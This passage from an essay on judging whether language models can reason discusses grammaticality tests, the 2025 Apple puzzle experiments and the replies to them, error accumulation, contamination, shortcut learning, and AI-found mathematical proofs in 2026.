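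Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, accused Hu, Mahowald and colleagues of holding machines to a lower standard than people. People had judged sentences one at a time, whereas the models now only had to favour the better of two. Leivada and colleagues argued that if a model's probabilities contain knowledge of grammar, some probability cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones. The best cut-off they could find sorted only 58% to 60% of sentences correctly, about the same as the models' original scores. They also found generous marking in a separate test, in which newer models had beaten people. The models were supposed to answer C for correct or N for incorrect, but Hu, Mahowald and colleagues marked one right when it wrote "I will be meeting with John and Karen C".

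The complaint about marking is fair, since no examiner would accept that answer from a person. The cut-off test is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because a long sentence full of rare words is improbable however good its grammar, so a single cut-off will reject many correct sentences. Lappin describes earlier work in which researchers had to correct for sentence length and word frequency before a model's probabilities corresponded well to people's judgements.

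The two sides seem to have measured different abilities. Comparing pairs shows that a model's predictions are sensitive to grammar, while asking the question shows whether it can report on grammar. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) accepts both findings for models without conversational training. These models' probabilities reflect grammatical knowledge, but the models appear unable to give explicit judgements. People can do both, so Leivada and colleagues are right that a real difference remains between people and these models.

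A deeper objection is that the distinction between competence and performance may not apply to language models. We excuse people's slips because we have independent evidence that they get tired and distracted and have limited memories. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) argues that nobody has a clear theory of the corresponding limits in language models, so we aren't entitled to excuse their errors. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) adds that there is no reason to think more time or working memory would change how current models handle nested sentences.

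The claim about time may hold for nested grammar, but it fails for many reasoning problems. Muennighoff and colleagues found that letting a model write more before answering improved its results on difficult mathematics and science questions. The point about missing theories is harder to answer. Without some independent check, a defender could say after any failure that the model had the ability but something must have got in the way, and that claim is worthless because no result could count against it. The same defence would work for ELIZA, or for a pocket calculator that failed the riddle.

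### What makes an excuse acceptable

If an obstacle caused a failure, the system should succeed when a tester removes it. The spaced-out letters and the counting program are checks of this kind. An obstacle proposed after a failure is only a guess until someone tries removing it.

Such a check can also count against the system. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. In the 1970s researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone considers it safer to conclude from this that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language, because the experiment ruled out the most obvious other explanation for their failure to speak.

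Firestone gives a similar case for machines, in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. The networks did at best slightly better than chance. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples. The networks chose between the same two answers as people, and nothing about the pictures obviously favoured human vision. This is good evidence that those networks lacked the ability, though they were much simpler than the models behind today's chatbots.

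Ruth gets nearly all her evidence from the retest. By the illustrative figures used earlier, a failure without room to write left the probability that the chatbot reasons at about 49%. Retesting it on a new riddle with room to write raises that to about 87% if it succeeds and lowers it to about 24% if it fails again. A defender who then thinks of another obstacle can have another retest, but has to accept the 24% until then.

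Help given to a model must not do the work that the test is supposed to measure. Letting the model use a counting program is fair in a test of analogies but would invalidate a test of counting. Similarly, a model can learn what the task is from two example sentences, but it might learn the answers from two thousand.

### Choosing a test

Before choosing a task, Ruth has to decide which ability she means. Grzankowski and colleagues warn against defining an ability so narrowly that the definition includes every human quirk, or so broadly that a chess computer counts as having beliefs. Which answers count as correct also depends on this decision. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 25 models and 313 people identical questions. In one, Mary promised Paul €50 if he mowed the lawn, and he didn't mow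 it. The question was whether, based on what Mary said, he got the money. The expected answer was no, and people gave the expected answer to such questions more than 88% of the time. Strictly, though, Mary's promise doesn't settle whether Paul got €50, because he might have earned it some other way.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which mostly kept to strict logic, scored 11% on these questions. Llama 3.3, which treated every "if" as "only if", scored 97%. Morosi and colleagues wanted to know whether models interpret such sentences as people do. Their answer key is reasonable for that purpose, but a test of logic would have needed a different one. Even people gave the expected answer only 57% of the time on another type of question, about sentences like "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven."

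The best format depends on whether Ruth would rather avoid missing an ability or crediting the system with one it lacks. Offering a choice of answers makes her less likely to miss an ability, because the system doesn't have to produce the answer itself, but a system that guesses between two options will be right half the time. A written answer is harder to get right by luck, so a pass is stronger evidence that the system has the ability, though a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

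A tester who wants to know what the model can do should allow help, such as clear instructions, an example or two and room to write. If she is deciding whether to rely on the product for her work, she should test it exactly as she will use it, because any failure then matters, whatever caused it.

The human baseline should come from real people who took the same test under the same conditions. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* observes that critics examine a machine's score closely but rarely ask how researchers chose and scored the people it is compared with. People make mistakes too. *Language models and psychological sciences* cites a finding that about 20% of people think 400 is more even than 798. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against expecting near-perfect scores from models while dismissing people's errors as slips. Requiring perfect scores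 still makes sense for a product that must not make mistakes, such as one that calculates drug doses, but falling short doesn't show that a system can't reason.

Testing several variants of a question, and repeating each one, reduces the chance that a failure comes from odd wording or an unlucky sample. The most useful variants change one possible obstacle at a time, because the pattern of passes and failures then shows which explanation is right. Changing only the names in a well-known riddle is less useful because the training data may contain a very similar one, which matters most when interpreting a success.

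Ruth could write six new riddles and give each to the chatbot several times, in a new conversation each time, sometimes requiring an immediate answer and sometimes letting it write first. She could also give the riddles to a dozen friends and make half of them answer on the spot. If the chatbot and her friends fail only when they have to answer at once, she should blame the time limit. If her friends solve most of the riddles when they have time to think and the chatbot still solves none, she has a much better case than she had with the sugar cube.

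## Reading a failure: the puzzle experiments of 2025 and the replies

In June 2025 six Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), still the best-known version of the robustness argument. They gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. Every model solved the easy puzzles but failed almost every time once the puzzles passed a certain size. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* quotes a reader who declared that Apple had just proved such models "don't actually reason at all".

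Other researchers have since attacked, defended and repeated the experiments, so we can check which explanations of the failure hold up.

### What the puzzles demanded

The most famous of the four puzzles is Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of discs on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

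Three discs take seven moves. The small disc goes to the third peg, the medium one to the second peg, and the small one onto the medium one. That frees the large disc to move to the third peg. The small disc then goes back to the first peg, the medium one onto the large one, and the small one on top.

The same plan works for any number of discs. To move *n* discs, move the *n* − 1 smaller ones to the middle peg, move the largest, then move the *n* − 1 smaller ones on top of it. There is no shortcut, because the largest disc can't move until all the others are out of its way on a single peg. If M(*n*) is the smallest possible number of moves, then:

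M(*n*) = 2 × M(*n* − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1

Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. Eight discs take 255, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. The method fits in one sentence, but a complete answer for ten discs lists more than a thousand moves, and one illegal move makes the whole answer wrong.

In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping them through a single gap. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a target stack. The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding discs, checkers, people or blocks, without changing the rules.

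The researchers preferred puzzles to mathematics exams partly because models may have seen the exam questions in training. On one American mathematics contest, people did better in 2025 than in 2024, while models did worse, which suggests the 2024 questions may have been in the training data.

### The collapse

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models with and without written reasoning. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes and paired the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and a simulator checked every move.

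On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. In one Tower of Hanoi example with two discs, Claude found the three-move solution at once and then went over it six more times. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models had a clear advantage. On the hardest, both types scored zero, though the reasoning models' scores fell to zero at a higher difficulty, around eight discs in Tower of Hanoi.

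The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but began to write less near the point of collapse, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. They expected this to be much easier than finding a solution, but the models collapsed at about the same point. This result is striking for Tower of Hanoi but less so for Checker Jumping, because the method they supplied there was to try every legal move and backtrack from dead ends, which left the model to do all the searching.

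### Room for the answer

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the most widely shared reply, was a joke and credits Claude with most of the writing. The Decoder reports that Lawsen was surprised that so many people took it seriously. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "error-ridden" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But Kellogg (2025) noted in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* that the reply also identified real problems with the experiments, so its objections need checking one at a time.

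Lawsen first objected that the models ran out of tokens. Writing down one move takes about 10 tokens, so a fifteen-disc solution would need about 328,000, and the limit for Claude and DeepSeek was 64,000. No model could have given a full answer within that limit, whatever its ability. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped all sizes above twelve discs, the largest size that fits.

But the collapse came much earlier. A full answer for eight discs needs only about 2,550 tokens, so a model could have written it out 25 times. In an early version of his reply, Lawsen assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step. By that calculation, the largest puzzle that would fit has six or seven discs, almost exactly where the collapse begins. Models don't do this, and Lawsen concedes in the corrected version that they fail well before they run out of tokens.

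Lawsen then argued that models cut their answers short on purpose, and quoted one output that gave the reason for stopping as "to avoid making this too long". This could explain a list of moves that ends early, but not an illegal move. With eight discs, the first error typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and with ten discs after about 100 of the 1,023.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs, so a limit on the length of a single answer was not the main cause, at least for that model. When they had two copies of the model take turns, the pair began to struggle with only four discs. Most of those attempts contained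 no illegal moves, but the copies moved discs back and forth indefinitely without getting closer to the goal.

The drop in written reasoning is harder to interpret. In *The rise of reasoning machines* (Interconnects, 2025), the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert compares it to a student leaving a very hard exam early, knowing they can do nothing more. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues similarly suggest that the model implicitly recognises that the task is beyond it. Nobody has shown that this happens inside the models. But people who can reason also give up on problems, so writing less near the point of failure is weak evidence about whether a system reasons.

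### Crossings that nobody could make

Lawsen's second objection was right, and it was the most embarrassing for Apple. In River Crossing, the boat for larger groups held three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs. Apple included such cases and counted them as failures.

Failing an impossible puzzle has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, because a perfect reasoner and a system that can't reason would both fail it. Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles from the revised paper. They also pointed out that the models they tested had mostly started failing at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 crossings. The first mistake typically came by the fourth crossing.

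Those early failures are among the critics' best evidence, because length can't explain them. The revised paper includes Claude's reasoning for a puzzle with two pairs. Claude rejected several safe crossings as violations of the rule about agents. Its final plan, which it called perfect, left one actor with the other's agent.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings. It had little trouble with the puzzles that used a boat for two, including the three-pair puzzle, and it reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. A boat for four makes the puzzle easy, because two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is over. No actor ever leaves their own agent, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. The result shows that a model could carry out a simple routine for nearly 200 steps without a mistake,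 but it is weak evidence about planning. Gemini found the puzzle hardest with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work.

Lawsen noticed a smaller flaw in the Blocks World test. The prompt required the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any correct one. Finding the shortest is much harder in general, so a model that followed its instructions may have done extra work that didn't affect its score.

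### A program in place of a list

Lawsen also asked four models to write a short program that would print the solution for fifteen discs. They were very accurate, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise rate, and they used under 5,000 tokens. One of the models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose accuracy had collapsed at about half as many discs when it had to list the moves.

Shojaee and colleagues were not persuaded by answers given as code, because programs for Tower of Hanoi are all over the internet and a model could have memorised one. They compare a model that uses code to a student who wants software to do the integration in a mathematics exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why we should judge the model without its tools, given that products such as ChatGPT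 can run code.

Both sides have a point, because Chan is asking about the product, while Shojaee and colleagues are asking what the model can work out by itself. On the second question, a memorised program is poor evidence of reasoning, but it does show that the models had access to the method. This fits Apple's own finding that supplying the method didn't help. The models already had it but couldn't carry it out hundreds of times in a row.

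Shojaee and colleagues also asked how a model that can't reliably perform a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. That worry was reasonable in June 2025, but Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that AI agents have transformed software engineering since that autumn. Failure on long lists of moves therefore turned out to be a poor predictor of what models could do with code.

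### How small errors add up

A small, constant error rate can produce a sudden collapse that looks like the limit of a model's understanding. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes a list of *L* moves with probability *p* raised to the power *L*. The table shows how quickly this probability falls as the number of discs grows.

| Discs | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
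|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In the 99% column, a solver that succeeds about three times in four with five discs almost never succeeds with nine, even though it is equally accurate on every move in both puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation, that the errors come from chance in picking each token. They ran DeepSeek-R1 again so that it always picked the most probable token, and it still collapsed. It did slightly worse, failing every time with eight discs, where before it had succeeded in 18% of attempts. So chance in picking tokens is not the main cause. But a model can also miscalculate which token is most probable, and removing chance doesn't prevent that.

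Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, think this is what happens. They trace the errors to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. On long tasks made of many similar tokens, the model pays slightly too much attention to irrelevant ones. These small errors accumulate, and once their total passes a threshold, a wrong token wins. Because the errors are related to one another, the simple formula behind the table doesn't fit their data well. Theirs amounts to this:

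accuracy = probability that Z₁² + … + Z_q² is less than *q* / (*r* × *c*²)

*c* is the length of the task, *r* is a noise rate, *q* is roughly the number of different ways to go wrong, and each Z is a random number from a standard bell curve. Accuracy stays near 100% while *c* is small, then drops steeply as *c* grows.

To test this on Tower of Hanoi, they gave the models a rule that leaves nothing to work out. The disc to move at each step depends on the step number in binary. Step 12, for example, is 1100, and the last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. They also labelled the ten discs randomly so that a memorised solution would be useless. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the predicted curve.

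The formula also did well on most of the other seven tasks they tried. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition but worked once they made the model use one fixed method, which suggests that the model had been switching between methods. The paper discloses that Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, but the data are public.

Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the collapse is not a failure of reasoning, since the prompt left nothing to reason out. Shojaee and colleagues had seen much the same result when they supplied the method, and took it as a sign that models are limited in following logical steps. The two teams agree about what the models did but disagree about whether following a rule exactly, many times over, is part of reasoning. By Lawrence and Maasch's definition it is, because a step is valid only if it applies a rule exactly. By Nwadike and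 colleagues' definition, following a fixed procedure isn't reasoning because it involves no search, so failing at it can't show that reasoning is absent.

Accumulated noise doesn't explain every failure. A puzzle with two actors and two agents is too short for much noise to accumulate, and when two copies of Gemini move discs back and forth endlessly, it looks more like a failure to maintain a plan. *LEAD* (2026) describes a better way to separate such causes. It gives the model the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and asks for each move and the resulting position. The tester can then see whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of the pieces.

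### Newer models

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, but that it would be interesting to revisit the results. The article doesn't explain what the quirk was or describe a test, and Bubeck works for a company that sells reasoning models.

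Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on newer models in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They used nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, and six models, among them GPT-5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. They still found sharp collapses, and more written reasoning didn't reliably help. This is good evidence that the problem persisted in models newer than those Apple tested. It doesn't contradict Bubeck, because the models in this study were older than GPT-5.5.

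Their interpretation is weaker than their data. They proposed that a system genuinely reasoning step by step would get worse gradually, while one relying on learned patterns would collapse abruptly. But a solver that applies the right method and makes one error in a hundred moves would also collapse abruptly, according to the formula behind the table above, which appears in their own paper.

Other work from 2026 finds the same weakness outside these puzzles, and finds that tools reduce it. Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on tasks that require keeping track of a changing situation. Without help, their accuracy fell below 50% after 19 to 31 steps. On one test, models with tools scored 76% to 94%, compared with 17% to 42% for models that relied on written reasoning alone. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports an even larger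 gap on long circuit problems, where accuracy was 1% without tools and 88% when models could write and run code. These models had to write the code themselves, so they could evidently work out what needed computing.

If Bubeck is right, newer models may no longer need that help for Tower of Hanoi, but they still have other problems with consistency. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models answer simple questions consistently when the questions are repeated or slightly changed. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) reports that top models still struggle with it.

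### What the collapse is evidence for

Lambert argues that individual failures can't prove that an ability is absent, and that small, contained problems are the way to find out whether models can reason at all. This is logically right, but a failure can still be evidence without being proof, and the strength of that evidence depends on the conditions under which a model fails. The models Apple tested were nearly perfect with five discs, which takes 31 moves. Failing with three discs and plenty of room to write would have been much stronger evidence against them.

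Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory has published similar results, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system ought to follow an algorithm reliably, whatever people call the process. This standard makes a failure easier to interpret, because the simulator shows whether the system did the job.

The collapse is therefore relevant both to the claim that the models of 2025 do some reasoning and to the claim that they can reliably carry out hundreds of steps without tools. The figures in the table are again illustrative, and each row starts from even odds.

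| Claim | When judged | Chance of the collapse if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do some reasoning | Before the replies | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 17% |
| They do some reasoning | After the replies | 85% | 95% | 0.89 | 47% |
| They execute long procedures reliably | Before the replies | 2% | 95% | 0.02 | 2% |
| They execute long procedures reliably | After the replies | 5% | 95% | 0.05 | 5% |

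Before the replies, Ruth might have thought that a system able to reason had only a 20% chance of collapsing like this, since the method is so simple. The collapse would then have lowered her probability that the system reasons at all to 17%. The work on accumulated errors shows that the 20% was far too low. A reasoner with a 99% chance of getting each move right would fail with eight discs 92% of the time. A person listing the 255 moves without touching the discs might not do much better, though Shojaee and colleagues didn't test any people. If Ruth replaces the 20% with a more realistic 85%, the collapse hardly changes her probability that the system reasons.

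The replies did almost nothing to show that the models are reliable. If we exclude the river crossings that had no solution and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that were too large to write out in full, the models still made illegal moves long before they reached their output limits, even when they were given the method. These errors make the models unreliable, whatever caused them.

The experiments support the conclusion that, without tools, those models could not reliably carry out long procedures, and that some of them also made mistakes in checking the rules of short puzzles. They don't support the conclusion that the models did no reasoning, and Apple's medium-difficulty results point slightly the other way, because written reasoning helped there. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus himself describes the result as a failure to reason "reliably" on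 problems unlike those in the training data, though much of the popular discussion left that word out.

Daniel's sister would need only the conclusion about reliability. Suppose she has 300 hospital bills and wants the chatbot to work out what the insurer still owes. If it adds them up one by one in its written reasoning, one slip could make the total wrong, and she couldn't easily tell. She should ask it to write and run a program instead, and check a few bills by hand.

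## Reading a success: memorised answers, shortcuts and new proofs

Suppose Ruth's chatbot had answered "a coffee bean". Under the illustrative figures used earlier, that answer would raise the probability that it can reason from 50% to about 88%. But the assumed 10% chance that a system that can't reason would pass depends on the chatbot never having seen the riddle. If the training text included a puzzle website with the riddle and its answer, a system that can't reason might get it right 90% of the time, and one that can reason perhaps 95%. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.06, and the right answer would raise the probability from 50% to about 51%.

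Critics who attribute a chatbot's success to something other than reasoning have to remove the suspected cause and test again. The same applies to defenders who attribute a failure to something other than a lack of reasoning.

### Answers seen in training

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training text. The simplest way to check for it is to write new questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school problems that developers had long used to compare models. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models of the time showed little sign of this, so contamination couldn't explain their high scores.

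Another check is to alter the old questions. Also in 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, several of whom later worked on the puzzle experiments, created GSM-Symbolic by turning GSM8K questions into templates and filling them with new names and numbers. A model that works out its answers should do about equally well on every version, but scores varied between versions and fell more when the numbers changed than when only the names did.

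The researchers also added remarks that made no difference to the answer. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. They can't have memorised that mistake from the original question, which had no small kiwis. More likely they had picked up the habit of using every number given, which works on most school problems. Many children do the same when they are told that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain is. They add the two numbers and answer 36.

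### Right answers from the wrong rule

Even a new test can contain clues that give away the answers. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite a finding by Chung and colleagues that GPT-3.5 scored higher on two logic tests when the prompt told it to *avoid* logical reasoning. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the finding counts against the tests, since a model could evidently earn marks on them without reasoning logically.

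Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found something similar with visual analogy puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Quanta Magazine reports that reasoning models did very well, but often by using what the researchers called "surface-level 'shortcuts'". The group discovered this by asking the models for the rule as well as the finished grid.

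Suppose that in every example the tallest shape survives and the others vanish. A model that receives the grid as numbers, one for each colour, might use the rule that the shape with the highest number survives. It would get the puzzle right until somebody changed the colours. Finding a rule that fits all the examples is still a kind of reasoning, though not about height. So a shortcut like this is good evidence that the model lacks the concept the puzzle was meant to test, but much weaker evidence that it can't reason.

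In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues described another way a model can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. They called it "Potemkin understanding", after the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. When they asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, it correctly said that alternate lines rhyme. When they asked it to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't.

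They argue more generally that passing an exam, which can ask only a small set of questions, shows understanding if any misunderstanding a test-taker might plausibly have would lead to at least one wrong answer. Exams often work for people because people misunderstand things in a few familiar ways. A pupil who adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms will say that ½ + ⅓ is ⅖, so one question is enough to catch the mistake. A model might misunderstand fractions in a way that no pupil ever has. It could then get every exam question right but go wrong on questions that no examiner thought worth asking.

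Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misclassified more than a quarter of the examples and made mistakes in about 40% of the tasks that involved writing or editing an example.

The argument about exams seems right, and a good definition is poor evidence that a model can use a concept. The rhyme example is less convincing, because tokens hide how words sound much as they hide spelling. People can also define a concept and then misapply it, as students do in statistics homework. And if models make mistakes that people don't, a failure on a question written for people is harder to interpret too. For example, we would worry more about a person who answered "a sugar cube" and defended it line by line than about a chatbot that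 did the same.

### The same rule with a thousand names

If a few questions can't represent a whole concept, a tester can generate as many as she likes. Jiang and Zhai did this in October 2026 with one of the simplest reasoning tasks: "Amy is in front of Bob. Bob is in front of Cal. Cal is in front of Dan. Is Amy in front of Dan?" The same rule applies however long the line is, and their program makes lines of 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 1,024 people, shuffles the sentences and always asks about the two people at the ends.

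The program also writes a second version of each problem with the same answer. For example, "Amy is in front of Bob" may become "Bob is behind Amy". A model gets full credit only if it answers both versions correctly, which lowers its chance of earning full credit on a yes-or-no problem by guessing from a half to a quarter.

With 4 people in line, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.3% and got both versions right 97% of the time. With 1,024, it averaged 73.1% but got both right only 56.8% of the time, close to the roughly 53% expected if its two answers were unrelated. So for the longest lines, getting one version right hardly predicted getting the other right.

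Changing the wording could matter as much as the length of the line. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left of" and "right of" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of these questions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

GPT-4.1 had to answer these questions without writing out any reasoning, which is a known obstacle. Jiang and Zhai removed that obstacle with a newer model, GPT-5.4, by varying how much it reasoned before answering. They also tried lines of 2,048 people.

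| Reasoning effort | Up to 1,024 people: original | Up to 1,024: reworded | 2,048 people: original | 2,048: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

At 2,048, the model at high effort still did well on the original wording but got more than a third of the questions wrong on the reworded version. Someone who saw only the results up to 1,024 would conclude that it had mastered the rule. Length may not be the only cause of the errors, because Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented the problems at 2,048.

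The training experiments show most clearly how a model's score can rise without the model gaining the ability being tested. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was trained on correct answers to ordering questions that used relations other than "in front of" and "behind". It then scored 100% on the relations it had practised, but 56.4% on "in front of" and "behind", compared with 55.6% before training.

Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for right answers and for agreement between versions, worked better. It raised the score on the unpractised words to 81.2%, but the gain was mostly on shorter lines. If a model answers "yes" a fraction *q* of the time, whatever the question, two of its answers will match with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². On lines of 256 or more people, the trained model's answers matched less often than that.

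Jiang and Zhai conclude that better performance doesn't establish competence across the family of problems. That is true, but their standard is very strict, since it requires a correct answer to every version at every size. They didn't test any people, but most of us would fail this standard for putting people in order, because hardly anyone could keep track of 1,024 shuffled names without making notes.

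They also point out that the test has a shortcut. A person at either end of the line appears in only one sentence, so if Amy's only sentence puts her in front of somebody, she must be at the very front, and the answer is yes. A model that found this trick could pass without linking any sentences together, so even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that it reasons in many steps. The failures also need explaining, because a model that used the trick reliably would have avoided them.

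### Three proofs from 2026

An unsolved mathematical problem has no answer to memorise. In 2026, AI models found proofs for several famous ones, with very different amounts of help.

The first was the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The task is to place *n* points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, each point has four neighbours at that distance. If the spacing shrinks to ⅕, each point has twelve, because a step of 3 one way and 4 the other also covers exactly 5 spacings. Finer grids give more pairs still, but the number grows only a little faster than *n*, roughly as *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n*, where *c* is a constant and the added fraction shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Most mathematicians believed that no arrangement could do essentially better.

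On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. It was a general-purpose reasoning model, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that OpenAI had not aimed it at this problem or trained it specifically for mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model did not use Lean, a program that checks proofs. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

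The model reached a new result with existing tools. Bubeck himself said that it "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Its new step seems to have been applying tools from a distant branch of mathematics to this problem. Human mathematicians improved substantially on the result within weeks, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reports.

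The second proof, of the Unique Games Conjecture, was among more than 370 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. The conjecture concerns problems such as dividing party guests between two rooms so that as many pairs of acquaintances as possible are in different rooms. A known fast method always gets within about 12% of the best division. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard, which almost certainly means that no fast method can do it.

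The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, printed her first reactions on his blog. In the messages quoted by Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, she calls the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She also writes that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the codes that specialists would have expected. (A code here is a way of writing information with built-in redundancy, so that a few spot checks reveal errors.)

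People chose the problems and decided what to publish, but they seem to have done little of the mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that most of the October results came from a single prompt. A Lean version of the Unique Games proof confirms that the proof is correct. Apparently no human had yet understood the proof when OpenAI released it.

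The third was the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which puts the tightest possible limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper.

A proof in Lean is a computer program, and a small core called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Within a day, volunteers established that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026) reports that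 a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors or hidden assumptions. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines.

Alpöge contributed far more than a prompt. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes, whose report Torres summarises, contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results. Alpöge steered the work towards an analogy with a simpler problem, and Claude did much of the rest, including work in areas of number theory that Alpöge hadn't mastered. The Riemann hypothesis result is the most impressive of the three, but it is the hardest to use as evidence of what a model can do alone.

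### What a new proof rules out

None of these models can have memorised its proof, because no such proof existed before. Each claim of a new proof needs checking against the existing literature. eWeek reports that critics earlier accused OpenAI of overstating GPT-5's role in solving other Erdős problems. The model had found solutions that were already in print.

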